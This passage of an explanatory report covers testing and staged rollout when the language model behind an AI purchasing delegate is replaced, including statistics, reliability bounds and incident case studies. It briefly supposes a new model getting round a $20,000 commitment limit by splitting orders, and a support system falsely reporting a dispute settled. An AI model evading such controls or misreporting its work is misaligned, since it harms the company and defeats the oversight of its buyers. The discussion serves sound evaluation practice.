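| Threshold | No breach in 300 varied cases | Quality no more than 2 points worse, rate of asking within 3 points | Nothing that a supplier would misunderstand |

Some differences in wording belong in the other columns. For example, "We could be flexible on delivery" and "we will accept any delivery date" differ by a few words, but the second is a concession and the company should judge it as one.

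Requiring a model to pass every test does not raise the chance of approving a bad one. A model that does not truly meet the price standard has at most a 5% chance of passing the price test, however many other tests it must also pass. But the requirement does make good models more likely to be rejected. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three. The company should plan for this by collecting more cases, since loosening a threshold after a failure would defeat the purpose of testing.

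### Why reruns are not new cases

A tester who can't get 3,000 cases might run the new model five times on each of the 600. This gives 3,000 answers, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the new model always misreads a certain kind of clause and none of the 600 cases includes one, rerunning them won't reveal the weakness.

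A standard correction estimates how many independent cases the answers are worth. If there are n cases with m runs each, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one case are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 600 cases, five runs of each and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between runs of the same case, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 714 independent cases. Reruns are still useful because they show how often the model's answer to the same contract changes. The tester should average the runs within each case and treat the case as the unit of analysis.

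Kang and colleagues do not say whether they treated the 480 runs in each condition (five for each of 96 items) as independent when calculating their intervals. The intervals around the compliance rates are somewhat wider than 480 independent runs would give, which suggests that they grouped the runs by item. If they did not, the interval of −1.8 to +3.5 is too narrow, and a correct one might extend beyond even a 4-point margin.

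Decisions from the same negotiation are also related. If the 600 decisions come from 150 negotiations, a model that misreads one supplier may get four decisions wrong for the same reason. Counting negotiations instead of decisions is safest, and contracts built from the same supplier's template may need grouping too.

### When a model does the judging

Companies often use another language model to judge large numbers of disagreements, which can bias an equivalence test in two ways.

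Random mistakes by the judge make the models look more alike than they are. With error rates like those of the judge in the *Gecko* study when the tools were real, a true gap of 3 points would appear as about 2.5. Sloppy measurement makes it harder for a trial to show that a new drug is better, but easier for an equivalence trial to succeed. EMA says that doubts about a trial's ability to detect real differences may make its result impossible to interpret.

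A judge may also favour one model. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that language-model judges can be swayed by the order and length of answers and can prefer their own outputs. They concede that their own judge's scoring might have varied with the model. They also left out 80 answers after the final challenge because the judge could not classify them, and 60 of those came from GLM. This removed 13 to 20 of GLM's 480 answers in each condition. If all the missing answers in the main condition were violations, GLM's compliance rate would be 2.5 to 3.9 points lower, several times the 0.7-point gap with DeepSeek. EMA asks that missing data be handled in a way that does not bias an equivalence comparison towards similarity. For a delegate, the cautious choice is to count the new model's unclear answers as failures and check whether it still passes.

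Casey and colleagues use a limited set of human judgements to calibrate automated scores, so that the final comparison accounts for the scorer's errors. The purchasing company can more easily have a human buyer judge the disagreements in its replay. The buyer can read 30 of them in an afternoon, and five verdicts could change the result.

### Sequential testing and AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) describes software that automates much of this for agents. It runs an agent repeatedly on a test scenario and returns one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". For example, an agent that must succeed 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of runs is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200. Inconclusive results go to a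 person, which seems better than forcing a pass or a fail.

The rule for comparing a new version with an old one is weaker. The new version fails if it is significantly worse and the drop is at least as large as a set limit. It passes if the difference is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that size. This is close to the approach that Schuirmann rejected, and it has the same flaw, which is that a model can lose its pass when more runs are added. Suppose the limit is a 10-point drop, and the old model succeeds in 90% of runs and the new one in 86%. With 215 runs of each model, the new one passes. With 1,000 runs of each and the same success rates, the drop is significant but still under the limit, so the result is inconclusive. A non-inferiority test would pass the model both times, by a wider margin with more runs.

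To save money, AgentAssay can use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time and that it succeeds at most 80% of the time. Each success moves the score a little towards "pass", and each failure moves it much further towards "fail". The test stops when the score crosses either boundary. With these rates, and error risks of 5% and 10%, about 20 successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure raises the number of successes required by about six.

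A sequential test suits a shadow run, where decisions arrive one at a time, because its boundaries allow for repeated checks. If a company instead recalculated an ordinary confidence interval every day and stopped as soon as the new model passed, the model would have many chances to pass by luck.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, with the same error guarantees. But every agent in that comparison succeeded in every run, so the test stopped at the same point each time. The 78% saving therefore reflects the chosen settings and is little evidence of how the test performs on a model that has become worse. Bhardwaj's formula predicts a saving of about half when the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents. Also, 22 runs of one scenario without a failure rule out only failure rates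 above about 13% for that scenario.

AgentAssay also computes a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of 14 numbers describing features of a run such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), while comparing success rates detected none. The changes may not have mattered, since no agent's success rate fell.

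Fingerprints can show a tester where to look, but they test for any difference, and two models will nearly always differ in something, such as the length of their answers. Fingerprints can also miss differences the principal cares about. For example, a delegate that accepts $19,000 and one that accepts $16,000 may use the same tools in the same order, at the same cost and with emails of the same length.

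The evaluation took 7,605 runs and cost $227, but the runs were short, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens depending on the model. Bhardwaj estimates that long tasks on the most expensive models cost $5 to $15 per run. At that price, running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### What recorded runs can and cannot replace

Bhardwaj's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from checking recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. According to the paper, four of six types of test can work this way: measuring which tools and situations the tests cover, checking runs against formal rules, checking that harmless changes to the input do not change the result, and, in part, checking whether the tests catch deliberately introduced faults.

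The claim does not hold for a change of model. Even if the old model was recorded accepting an exclusivity clause, no recording of it can show whether the new model would make the same mistake. According to Bhardwaj's own proof, detecting a regression requires new runs of the new version, and a table in the paper lists that test as impossible to do offline. Yet the paper reports a cost of zero per regression check in its experiment. The 100% figure can apply only to checks that never involve the new model.

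Checking that harmless changes, such as reordering a supplier's documents, don't affect behaviour also requires recordings of the same situation in both forms, which ordinary logs rarely contain. Recordings of long tasks have another limit. Gonuguntla found that most of a recorded run no longer applies once another model takes over early in the task.

Recordings can supply the old model's half of the comparison, which Bhardwaj estimates halves the cost of new runs. The company can also use them to find gaps in its evidence. If the delegate has ten tools and the recordings show it using three, the company has no evidence about the other seven. Finally, the company can test its own checks on the recordings, for example by confirming that the software meant to spot exclusivity clauses finds the ones already there.

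Before the vendor retires the old model, the company should run it several times on each of the 300 purpose-written clauses, as well as on each of the 600 logged situations, and record its answers. Otherwise the company will have no baseline for the cases the log covers least.

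## Does the old model's track record count for the new one?

Suppose the purchasing delegate has worked for a year without breaking its mandate, and the new model beats the old one on every published test. These results don't establish that the new model deserves at least as much trust as the old one earned, so the company may still learn something new from further testing.

Regulators accept versions of the argument that an old system's track record counts for its replacement. The FDA has a simplified route for new medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as its predecessor. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite both as examples of an intuition that nobody seemed to have put into mathematics. They split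 the intuition into two beliefs, that the old system was reliable and that the new one is no worse, and calculated what follows when neither is certain.

### The worst case for a replacement

Their measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails on a random request from its real workload. For the purchasing delegate, a demand could be one decision, and a failure could be one breach of a hard limit. Let p be the old model's probability of failure and c be the assessor's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new model's probability is no higher than p.

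If the new model is no worse, it fails with probability p at most. If it is worse, the assessor has not said how much worse, so the most cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The expected failure probability of the new model is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose the old model fails once in 10,000 decisions and the company is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The bound is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times the old failure rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so halving the doubt would roughly halve the bound, while a perfect record for the old model would still leave it at 1 in 100. To keep the bound within twice the old failure rate without any testing, the company would have to be 99.99% sure that the new model is no worse.

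### How sure can anyone be about an upgrade?

Even 99% confidence in the next model is hard to justify from a record of good replacements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, someone with no earlier opinion of it should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has replaced its delegate's model three times and the new model was never worse, the formula gives 80% confidence in the next replacement. Eight good replacements give 90%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that all the projects are alike.

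*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes six situations that support "confidence in improvement". The replacement may come from a better development process, or it may be the old system with known faults fixed or an independent safety check added. Two more situations involve tests that are deliberately harder than real use, and the last involves moving a proven product to an easier environment.

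A new language model is best described as the product of a better process, which makes a better model likely but not certain. The new model could be an unusually poor result of a good process, or the old one an unusually good result of a weaker process. The old track record is much stronger evidence when the new system is the old one with an added safety check, because it then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too. Changing the model gives no such guarantee, because even a better model can produce negative flips, which are failures on cases the old model handled correctly.

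Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues think this could reasonably be called too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record stays relevant. This objection is weaker for an AI delegate, because the model makes most of the delegate's decisions, so replacing it is not a small change.

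### What clean tests add

Testing the new model reduces the bound quickly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate by how much with *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests (the *prior distribution*) and revises those probabilities as results arrive. Few people can justify so detailed an opinion, so in the conservative version the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as p and c. Of all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the worst estimate after the tests.

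For example, a model that always fails can't pass a single test. After ten clean tests, the 1% of doubt does most damage if it falls on a model with a failure rate of about 9%, which is high enough to matter but still gives about a 38% chance of passing all ten. The bound falls from 101 failures per 10,000 decisions to 4.5. Their formula gives these bounds for an old model that fails once in 10,000:

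| Clean tests of the new model | 50% sure it is no worse | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,001 per 10,000 | 1,001 | 101 |
| 10 | 263 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 29 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The old model's record is some evidence about the new one. After 100 clean tests, a tester who ignored the old model and started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 98 failures per 10,000. Someone who knew the old model's failure rate and was 90% sure about the upgrade could expect 4.9 or fewer.

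However, no amount of clean testing brings the bound below the old model's rate of 1 in 10,000. The assessor has said only that the new model is probably no worse than the old one, and the most cautious reading is that it is exactly as bad.

These calculations also assume that the new model passes every test. If it fails one by accepting an exclusivity clause, the company might add a line to its instructions and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. They calculate how much more testing this takes to support a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. A tester who starts by treating all failure rates as equally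 likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if there is one failure. Under their conservative priors, the tester needs between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure, or between 52,000 and 63,000 with one.

### How much the old record proves about the old model

No company knows its old model's failure rate exactly, and a clean record says less about it than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

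t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after a year without a breach, the same model doing the same work has an even chance of another year without one. If the old model refused all nine exclusivity clauses in its log, the chance that it would have refused the next nine is also about even.

Very strong reliability claims need far more evidence than anyone can collect by testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement that a system have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. After a failure-free test of a thousand hours, an observer could accept that claim only if they had thought it almost as likely before the test. In one of their examples, the observer gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours beforehand. UK nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often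 than once in 10,000 demands, so the 1 in 10,000 in the example above is generous for a delegate.

Littlewood and colleagues also worked out the bound for an old system whose failure rate is uncertain. If the assessor has a doubt α (alpha) about whether the old rate is really below p, the bound before testing becomes

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

as long as c is larger than α. By the rule of three, 600 decisions without a breach make the company about 95% sure that the old model's rate was below 0.5%. If it is also 90% sure about the upgrade, the bound for the untested new model is about 15%. A hundred clean tests reduce it to about 0.56%, but it can never fall below 0.5%. For exclusivity clauses, nine refusals are so little evidence about the old model that its record offers the new one almost no support.

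The limit disappears if the assessor can defend some probability that the old system was perfect. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that the old failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure about the upgrade. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is still about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, the bound falls to about 1 in 27,000.

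Someone might defend such a belief about the short program that blocks commitments above $20,000, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. The program also stays in place when the model changes, so its record carries over almost in full. However, a new model may find ways around it that the old one never tried, such as splitting an order.

### Why the old model's record makes an optimistic starting point

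An assessor who is certain that the new model is at least as good as the old one might reuse the old one's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic once the new model starts passing tests, even though the prior assumes no improvement.

Suppose the company thinks the old model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 5% of some type of decision, and knows that the new model is no worse. The new model passes 100 tests. If the company reuses its beliefs about the old model, it will almost rule out the 5% rate, because a model that bad would pass 100 tests only 0.6% of the time. Its estimate of the new model's failure rate falls to 1.06%.

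But "no worse than 5%" also allows a failure rate of 2%, and a model with that rate passes all 100 tests about 13% of the time. If the old model's rate was 5% and the new one's is 2%, the tests are much weaker evidence against a poor model, and the estimate rises by about a fifth, to 1.27%. By reusing the old distribution, the company ruled out in advance the possibility that the new model is better than the old one but still not good.

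The relative gap between the cautious estimate and the one that reuses the old distribution widens with more testing. If the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands, then after 10,000 tests without a failure the cautious estimate is 1.4 failures per 10,000 demands, while reusing the old distribution gives about 0.8. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the cautious estimate is about three times as high as the other estimate.

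### Is the worst case too extreme?

A company that has replayed its log will have far more than ten clean tests, and ten are enough to remove the most extreme case, in which the new model fails on every decision. The bound for an untested model can look contrived because nobody would seriously expect a popular new model to fail that often. Littlewood and colleagues agree that some of their results are too conservative to be useful.

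Other worst cases are odder. Salako and colleagues consider a company that wants to be 95% sure that its self-driving car is as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The company is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that. The car has also driven in another city without a fatality, and the company is 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous. Their formula gives the distance the car must drive in the new city without a fatality:

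| Fatality-free miles in the old city | Fatality-free miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| Old city ignored | 75.5 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A moderately long clean record in the old city helps a great deal, but a short or extremely long one is worse than none. The company's stated beliefs allow that the car could be hopeless in the old city and excellent in the new one. A short clean record rules out that possibility, which was part of the company's reason for expecting an excellent car in the new city. The beliefs also allow that the car could be superb in the old city and slightly too dangerous in the new one, and a very long clean record makes that possibility more likely.

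Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, since experience would rarely support it. They reply that nothing the company stated rules it out. The assessor may have left out evidence that would rule it out, or may have made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities. The strange case may also be close to some plausible ones, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because its consequences are unwelcome.

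That reply is convincing if the method is used to check someone else's confident claim, which is how Littlewood and colleagues suggest using it when its own estimates are too cautious. If a deployer says a clean year makes testing unnecessary, the head of purchasing can work out how sure the deployer would have to be about the upgrade and ask for the evidence. The method is less suited to choosing between two models, because it compares worst cases that may both be very unlikely.

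### Failures that are not all or nothing

A delegate can fail in many ways that a yes-or-no measure doesn't capture. It might pay $300 too much, annoy a supplier, or accept an exclusivity clause that costs the company money for years. Reliability research on language models has often used a yes-or-no measure anyway. For example, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failing.

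Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues for grading failures by severity and stating exactly which ones a reliability claim covers. In one hypothetical example, a company accepts a particular version of a customer-support system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or a false report that the dispute is settled. Each of the purchasing company's thresholds could become a claim of this kind, with its own evidence from the old model's record.

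The worst-case argument also works with money. Suppose the old model wastes $100 on an average contract, the company is 99% sure that the new one wastes no more, and the software limit means that no contract can waste more than $20,000. The new model's expected waste is then at most

0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $299 per contract

With a $2,000 limit, the figure would be $119. The limit matters more here than the old model's record because it sets the cost of being wrong about the upgrade.

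### Tests that resemble each other

All the calculations so far assume that tests are independent, so passing one changes the expected result of the next only by changing the estimate of the failure rate. Some current methods for testing language models make the same assumption, including the one in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). But as the previous section showed, reruns and contracts from one template provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that even a small doubt about independence can change the conclusion.

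They imagined an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to cluster, so that one success makes the next more likely. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's cautious confidence in the software rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. A reliable system would produce a very long run of successes, but so would tests that were too easy or a judge who missed the failures. If the results cluster completely, a system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands can still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

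Adding more cases of the same kind can't settle this. The company can test the judge by including some contracts that the delegate plainly mishandled and checking that the judge marks them as failures. It can also take the test clauses from different suppliers and lawyers.

### Suppliers who change, and suppliers who attack

A model's failure rate depends on its workload. Zhao describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on how often each type appeared. Suppose the new model fails on 0.1% of ordinary decisions and 10% of disguised exclusivity clauses. If such clauses appear in 1.5% of decisions, it fails on about 0.25% overall. If suppliers start putting them into a fifth of their contracts, it fails on about 2.1%. The old model might have had a clean year because few suppliers used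 such clauses.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also covers an unchanged system in a new environment that people believe is no harder. Their example is the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. That belief turned out to be wrong. If a new model takes over while the delegate's suppliers are changing their tactics, the company needs to be confident about both changes.

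A company can allow for a changing workload by assessing each type of task separately and then combining the results over a range of plausible mixtures, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does for groups of language-model agents. The old log is useful here even if the company gives the new model no credit for its predecessor's decisions, because it shows what suppliers send and how often, and replacing the model doesn't change that.

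This approach fails against an opponent who chooses the inputs. A supplier that discovers a wording the new model accepts can put it in every contract, so a failure that would be rare in ordinary work happens every time. Zhao says that security needs an argument separate from any claim about reliability. To test for prompt injection, the company would have to attack the new model directly, because the old model's record shows only how that model handled the attacks people happened to try.

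## How is live authority handed to the new model in stages?

No supplier replies to the new model's offers during replays and shadow runs. Suppliers first reply in the canary rollout, when the new model handles part of the live traffic. Some defects will reach live use, because test environments never match the live one exactly and tests rarely cover every situation. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable software, exposing part of the traffic to these defects is safer than exposing all of it at once.

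CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a set-up of this kind at a company that runs kitchens for delivery restaurants. Its engineers divide the running copies of a program into baseline, canary and main groups. In such set-ups, the canary usually runs the new version while a baseline of the same size runs the old one. Software tracks measures such as how many database requests succeed and how long they take. If the canary does worse, engineers move its traffic back.

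This works because an online service may handle thousands of requests a minute, and a failed request usually produces an error. The purchasing delegate makes fewer than two decisions a day, most of them in negotiations that last weeks, and a bad contract produces no error. A dashboard like CloudKitchens' would show no problem if the delegate had just accepted an exclusivity clause.

### Assigning suppliers instead of messages

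A web service can send 5% of its requests to the new version at random. If the purchasing company did this with messages, a 20-message negotiation would have a 64% chance of containing at least one from the new model. Most suppliers would deal with both models in the same conversation, and the company could not tell which one had produced the result. The new model should therefore take over whole engagements.

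Assigning each negotiation to one model can still go wrong when a supplier has two negotiations open. Suppose the old model tells the carton supplier that the company never pays in under 30 days, while the new model, negotiating with the same supplier over packing tape, offers payment on delivery for a 2% discount. Both positions are within the mandate, but the supplier now knows that the first was a bluff. It is safer to keep each supplier with one model.

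The two models also share a budget. If $15,000 remains for packaging this quarter and each model commits $10,000 on the same afternoon, both stay within the $20,000 limit, but the company overspends by $5,000. Ordinary software should keep a single record of the remaining budget, the commitments so far and the head of purchasing's latest instructions, and both models should have to check that record before they commit to anything.

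A company with hundreds of suppliers can randomly choose which of them get the new model. If the head picked them, the easy ones might all go to the new model. Random choice makes the canary a *production experiment*, in which two versions do comparable work in the same weeks and the company compares the results. The company in the example has too few new contracts for such an experiment, as its timetable shows.

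### Three stages for the purchasing delegate

The first contracts should be new, small and easy to reverse, such as orders for standard spare parts that the company can return. Even a $900 cleaning contract can be risky if it contains an exclusivity clause or renews automatically for years. In the first stage, the new model should therefore use only the company's own order form and refer any contract written by a supplier to a person.

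Suppose that the replays and the first shadow runs take three weeks of the 60-day notice period, and that the delegate starts about 150 negotiations a year. The remaining 39 days would bring about 16 new ones. The company might divide them like this, with the head of purchasing setting the real figures:

| | Stage 1, days 22–35 | Stage 2, days 36–48 | Stage 3, from day 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the new model | New purchases up to $2,000 that the company can cancel | New contracts up to $10,000 | New contracts up to $20,000, then the open negotiations |
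| Cap | 4 contracts, $6,000 in total | 6 contracts, $35,000 in total | One open negotiation handed over at a time |
| Human check | A buyer reads every message the same day | A buyer reads each contract before the delegate signs | A buyer reads the first few messages in each inherited negotiation |

Software should enforce the caps. The old model keeps everything else, and the shadow run continues on its share of the work.

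The first two stages might include only eight negotiations, far too few for the statistical comparisons that the replay allows, but they can show things that no earlier test could. Real suppliers answer the new model's own offers, so the company sees the model's second and third moves. The model has to work from notes it wrote the week before. The company also learns whether the payment system accepts the model's orders or rejects them because the format has changed.

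Open negotiations come last because the new model has to continue from positions the old one took, and because some of the four may close before then. For each one that remains, a buyer should list what the delegate has promised, such as flexibility on delivery if the price comes down. The delegate's next message can restate the position and ask the supplier to confirm it, so that both sides have an agreed record. The best time to switch is just after a supplier makes an offer, because the shadow run will already show how the new model would answer it.

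The company should hand live authority to the new model before day 60, so that there is time to see how it performs while the old model can still take over again.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Before the rollout starts, the company should write down what will halt it. One breach of a hard limit should be enough. For ordinary errors, such as paying slightly too much, a sequential test of the kind described earlier can determine how many should halt it. The rule should also name the person who reads the delegate's output each day and can stop the rollout without asking anyone.

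The company also needs a rule for when the new model moves up a stage. "No complaints so far" is a weak rule, because a wrong delivery date or an unexpected charge may take weeks to surface. Engineers often add a *soak period*, in which they leave a change running at its current scale and wait for slow faults to appear. With only 60 days, the company must keep any soak period short, which is another reason to keep the early caps low.

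### Why a small canary rarely meets a rare failure

Suppose 1.5% of decisions involve an exclusivity clause, as in the company's log, and the new model wrongly accepts one such clause in ten. If the eight negotiations contain 32 decisions, there is about a 38% chance that at least one involves an exclusivity clause, and only about a 5% chance that the new model wrongly accepts one during the canary. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the company would need about 2,000 decisions, or more than three years of work. Small purchases on the company's own form will contain even fewer such clauses.

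Much larger rollouts have the same weakness. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Google's report on a failure that affected Google Cloud and other products. Google had added a usage-limit check and released it region by region. The faulty code never ran during the rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it.

The company can stage the rare case during the canary. One of its buyers could pose as a new supplier, negotiate with the live delegate by email, and send it a contract with a disguised exclusivity clause. The rest of the exchange would be real, so the model would have few clues that it was being tested, and the buyer could cancel the contract if the delegate signed.

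### When the canary meets the failure and nobody notices

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models, which affected users in August 2025 but were missed by its checks. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third could make the software drop the most likely next token.

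Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys to small canary groups. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users complained, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic released a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared. It does not report what the canary groups showed for each change, so it is unclear whether the groups were too small or the measurements were not sensitive enough.

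Counting affected requests also understated the problem. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others. Assigning each supplier to one model has a similar effect, since a bad model would do all its damage to a few relationships. An average over all the delegate's work would hide this, so the buyer should read the canary's negotiations one by one.

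Sonnet 4 kept its name throughout. If the purchasing company's old model got worse like this partway through a canary, the new one would look better without having improved. The company can guard against this by running both models on the same few test cases every day and watching for changes in either.

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in March and April 2026, one of which would have been especially bad for a delegate. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated changes, one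 of them an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic, made it hard to reproduce.

A purchasing delegate pauses for hours or days after nearly every message, so it could have triggered that bug in almost every negotiation. A canary limited to purchases that finish in one sitting would not have triggered it. The first stage should therefore include at least one contract that takes several days, and the canary must run on the exact set-up the delegate will use afterwards.

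Another of the three changes was an instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic released on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, included one on which both the new model and its predecessor scored 3% lower. Releasing the instruction and the model together made it harder to tell which had caused the complaints. A company changing its delegate's model should therefore leave the delegate's instructions and tools alone during the change, unless the new model cannot work with them.

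Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality. Many developers now use a *regression gate*, which automatically blocks a release if its tests fail, and AgentAssay's three verdicts could serve as one. But a gate can block only the faults its tests measure, and Anthropic's tests had found nothing wrong with the short-reply instruction.

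### Knight Capital's incomplete rollout

Going back to the old version can make matters worse, as it did for Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Its software made trades for about 45 minutes that lost the company more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a staged deployment that missed one server.

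On 27 July, Knight began installing new order-routing code, a few servers at a time, to prepare for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker in customers' orders that had once switched Power Peg on. The marker started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order and kept sending more. The server produced 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

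Knight had little chance of noticing the problem during the staged rollout, because the scheme didn't open until 1 August and the servers presumably received no orders of the new kind before the rollout ended. That morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg, but staff did not generally review such messages. Later, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced.

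Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those servers started Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have prevented the incident, and that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

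Knight's old code did harm because the marker's meaning had changed while the code was out of use. A delegate's notes can cause the same problem. Suppose the old model wrote "approved" beside a supplier only when the head of purchasing had agreed to a contract, but the new model writes it once it has checked the supplier's insurance. If the company restores the old model, that model may treat the new model's note as permission to buy.

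### What a rollback cannot undo

Switching back to the old model does not undo contracts the new model has signed. The company can cancel some, return some goods and ask suppliers to renegotiate, but it will have to honour the rest. The caps therefore have to limit total commitments as well as the size of each contract.

The restored old model also inherits the new model's promises. Suppose the new model told a supplier that the company would sign for two years if the price fell below $15,000, and the supplier agrees the day after the rollback. The old model has never accepted more than one year. If it refuses, the supplier may feel cheated and may have a legal claim. If it accepts, the company gets the contract that led it to withdraw the new model. A person has to decide, and the old model needs that decision in writing before it replies.

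Stopping the delegate and restoring the old model are therefore separate steps. The company should first block all outgoing messages and payments, then list what the new model has signed, offered and hinted at, and only then choose who carries on with each supplier. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, but a supplier will usually wait a day for a reply, so the company can stop the delegate early and often.

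The old model may also handle the new one's work badly. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, reading another model's free-form notes helped in one direction and hurt in the other, so a successful handover to the new model does not show that handing work back to the old one will succeed. The company can test this in a sandbox by having the new model start a negotiation and the old one finish it.

All of this is possible only until day 60. After that, the company can fall back on a human buyer or another model it has already tested, and it needs to choose between them before the old model becomes unavailable.

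### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The closest binding rules cover investment firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these firms to set out clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. The rules do not apply to a purchasing delegate, but several would suit one.

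Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that executes orders. The firm must be able to switch the algorithm off where necessary in stressed markets. It must also record what each material change to its trading software was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. A deployer could not complete such a record if its vendor rerouted requests to a newer model without telling it, because nobody on the deployer's side would have made or approved the change. To keep one, the deployer would have to specify an exact model version instead of an alias.

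Article 7 requires firms to do most of this testing in an environment separate from live trading. They may use a vendor's environment, but they remain fully responsible for the tests. By the same principle, a delegate's deployer would still have to do its own testing, even if the model's vendor supplied benchmark results.

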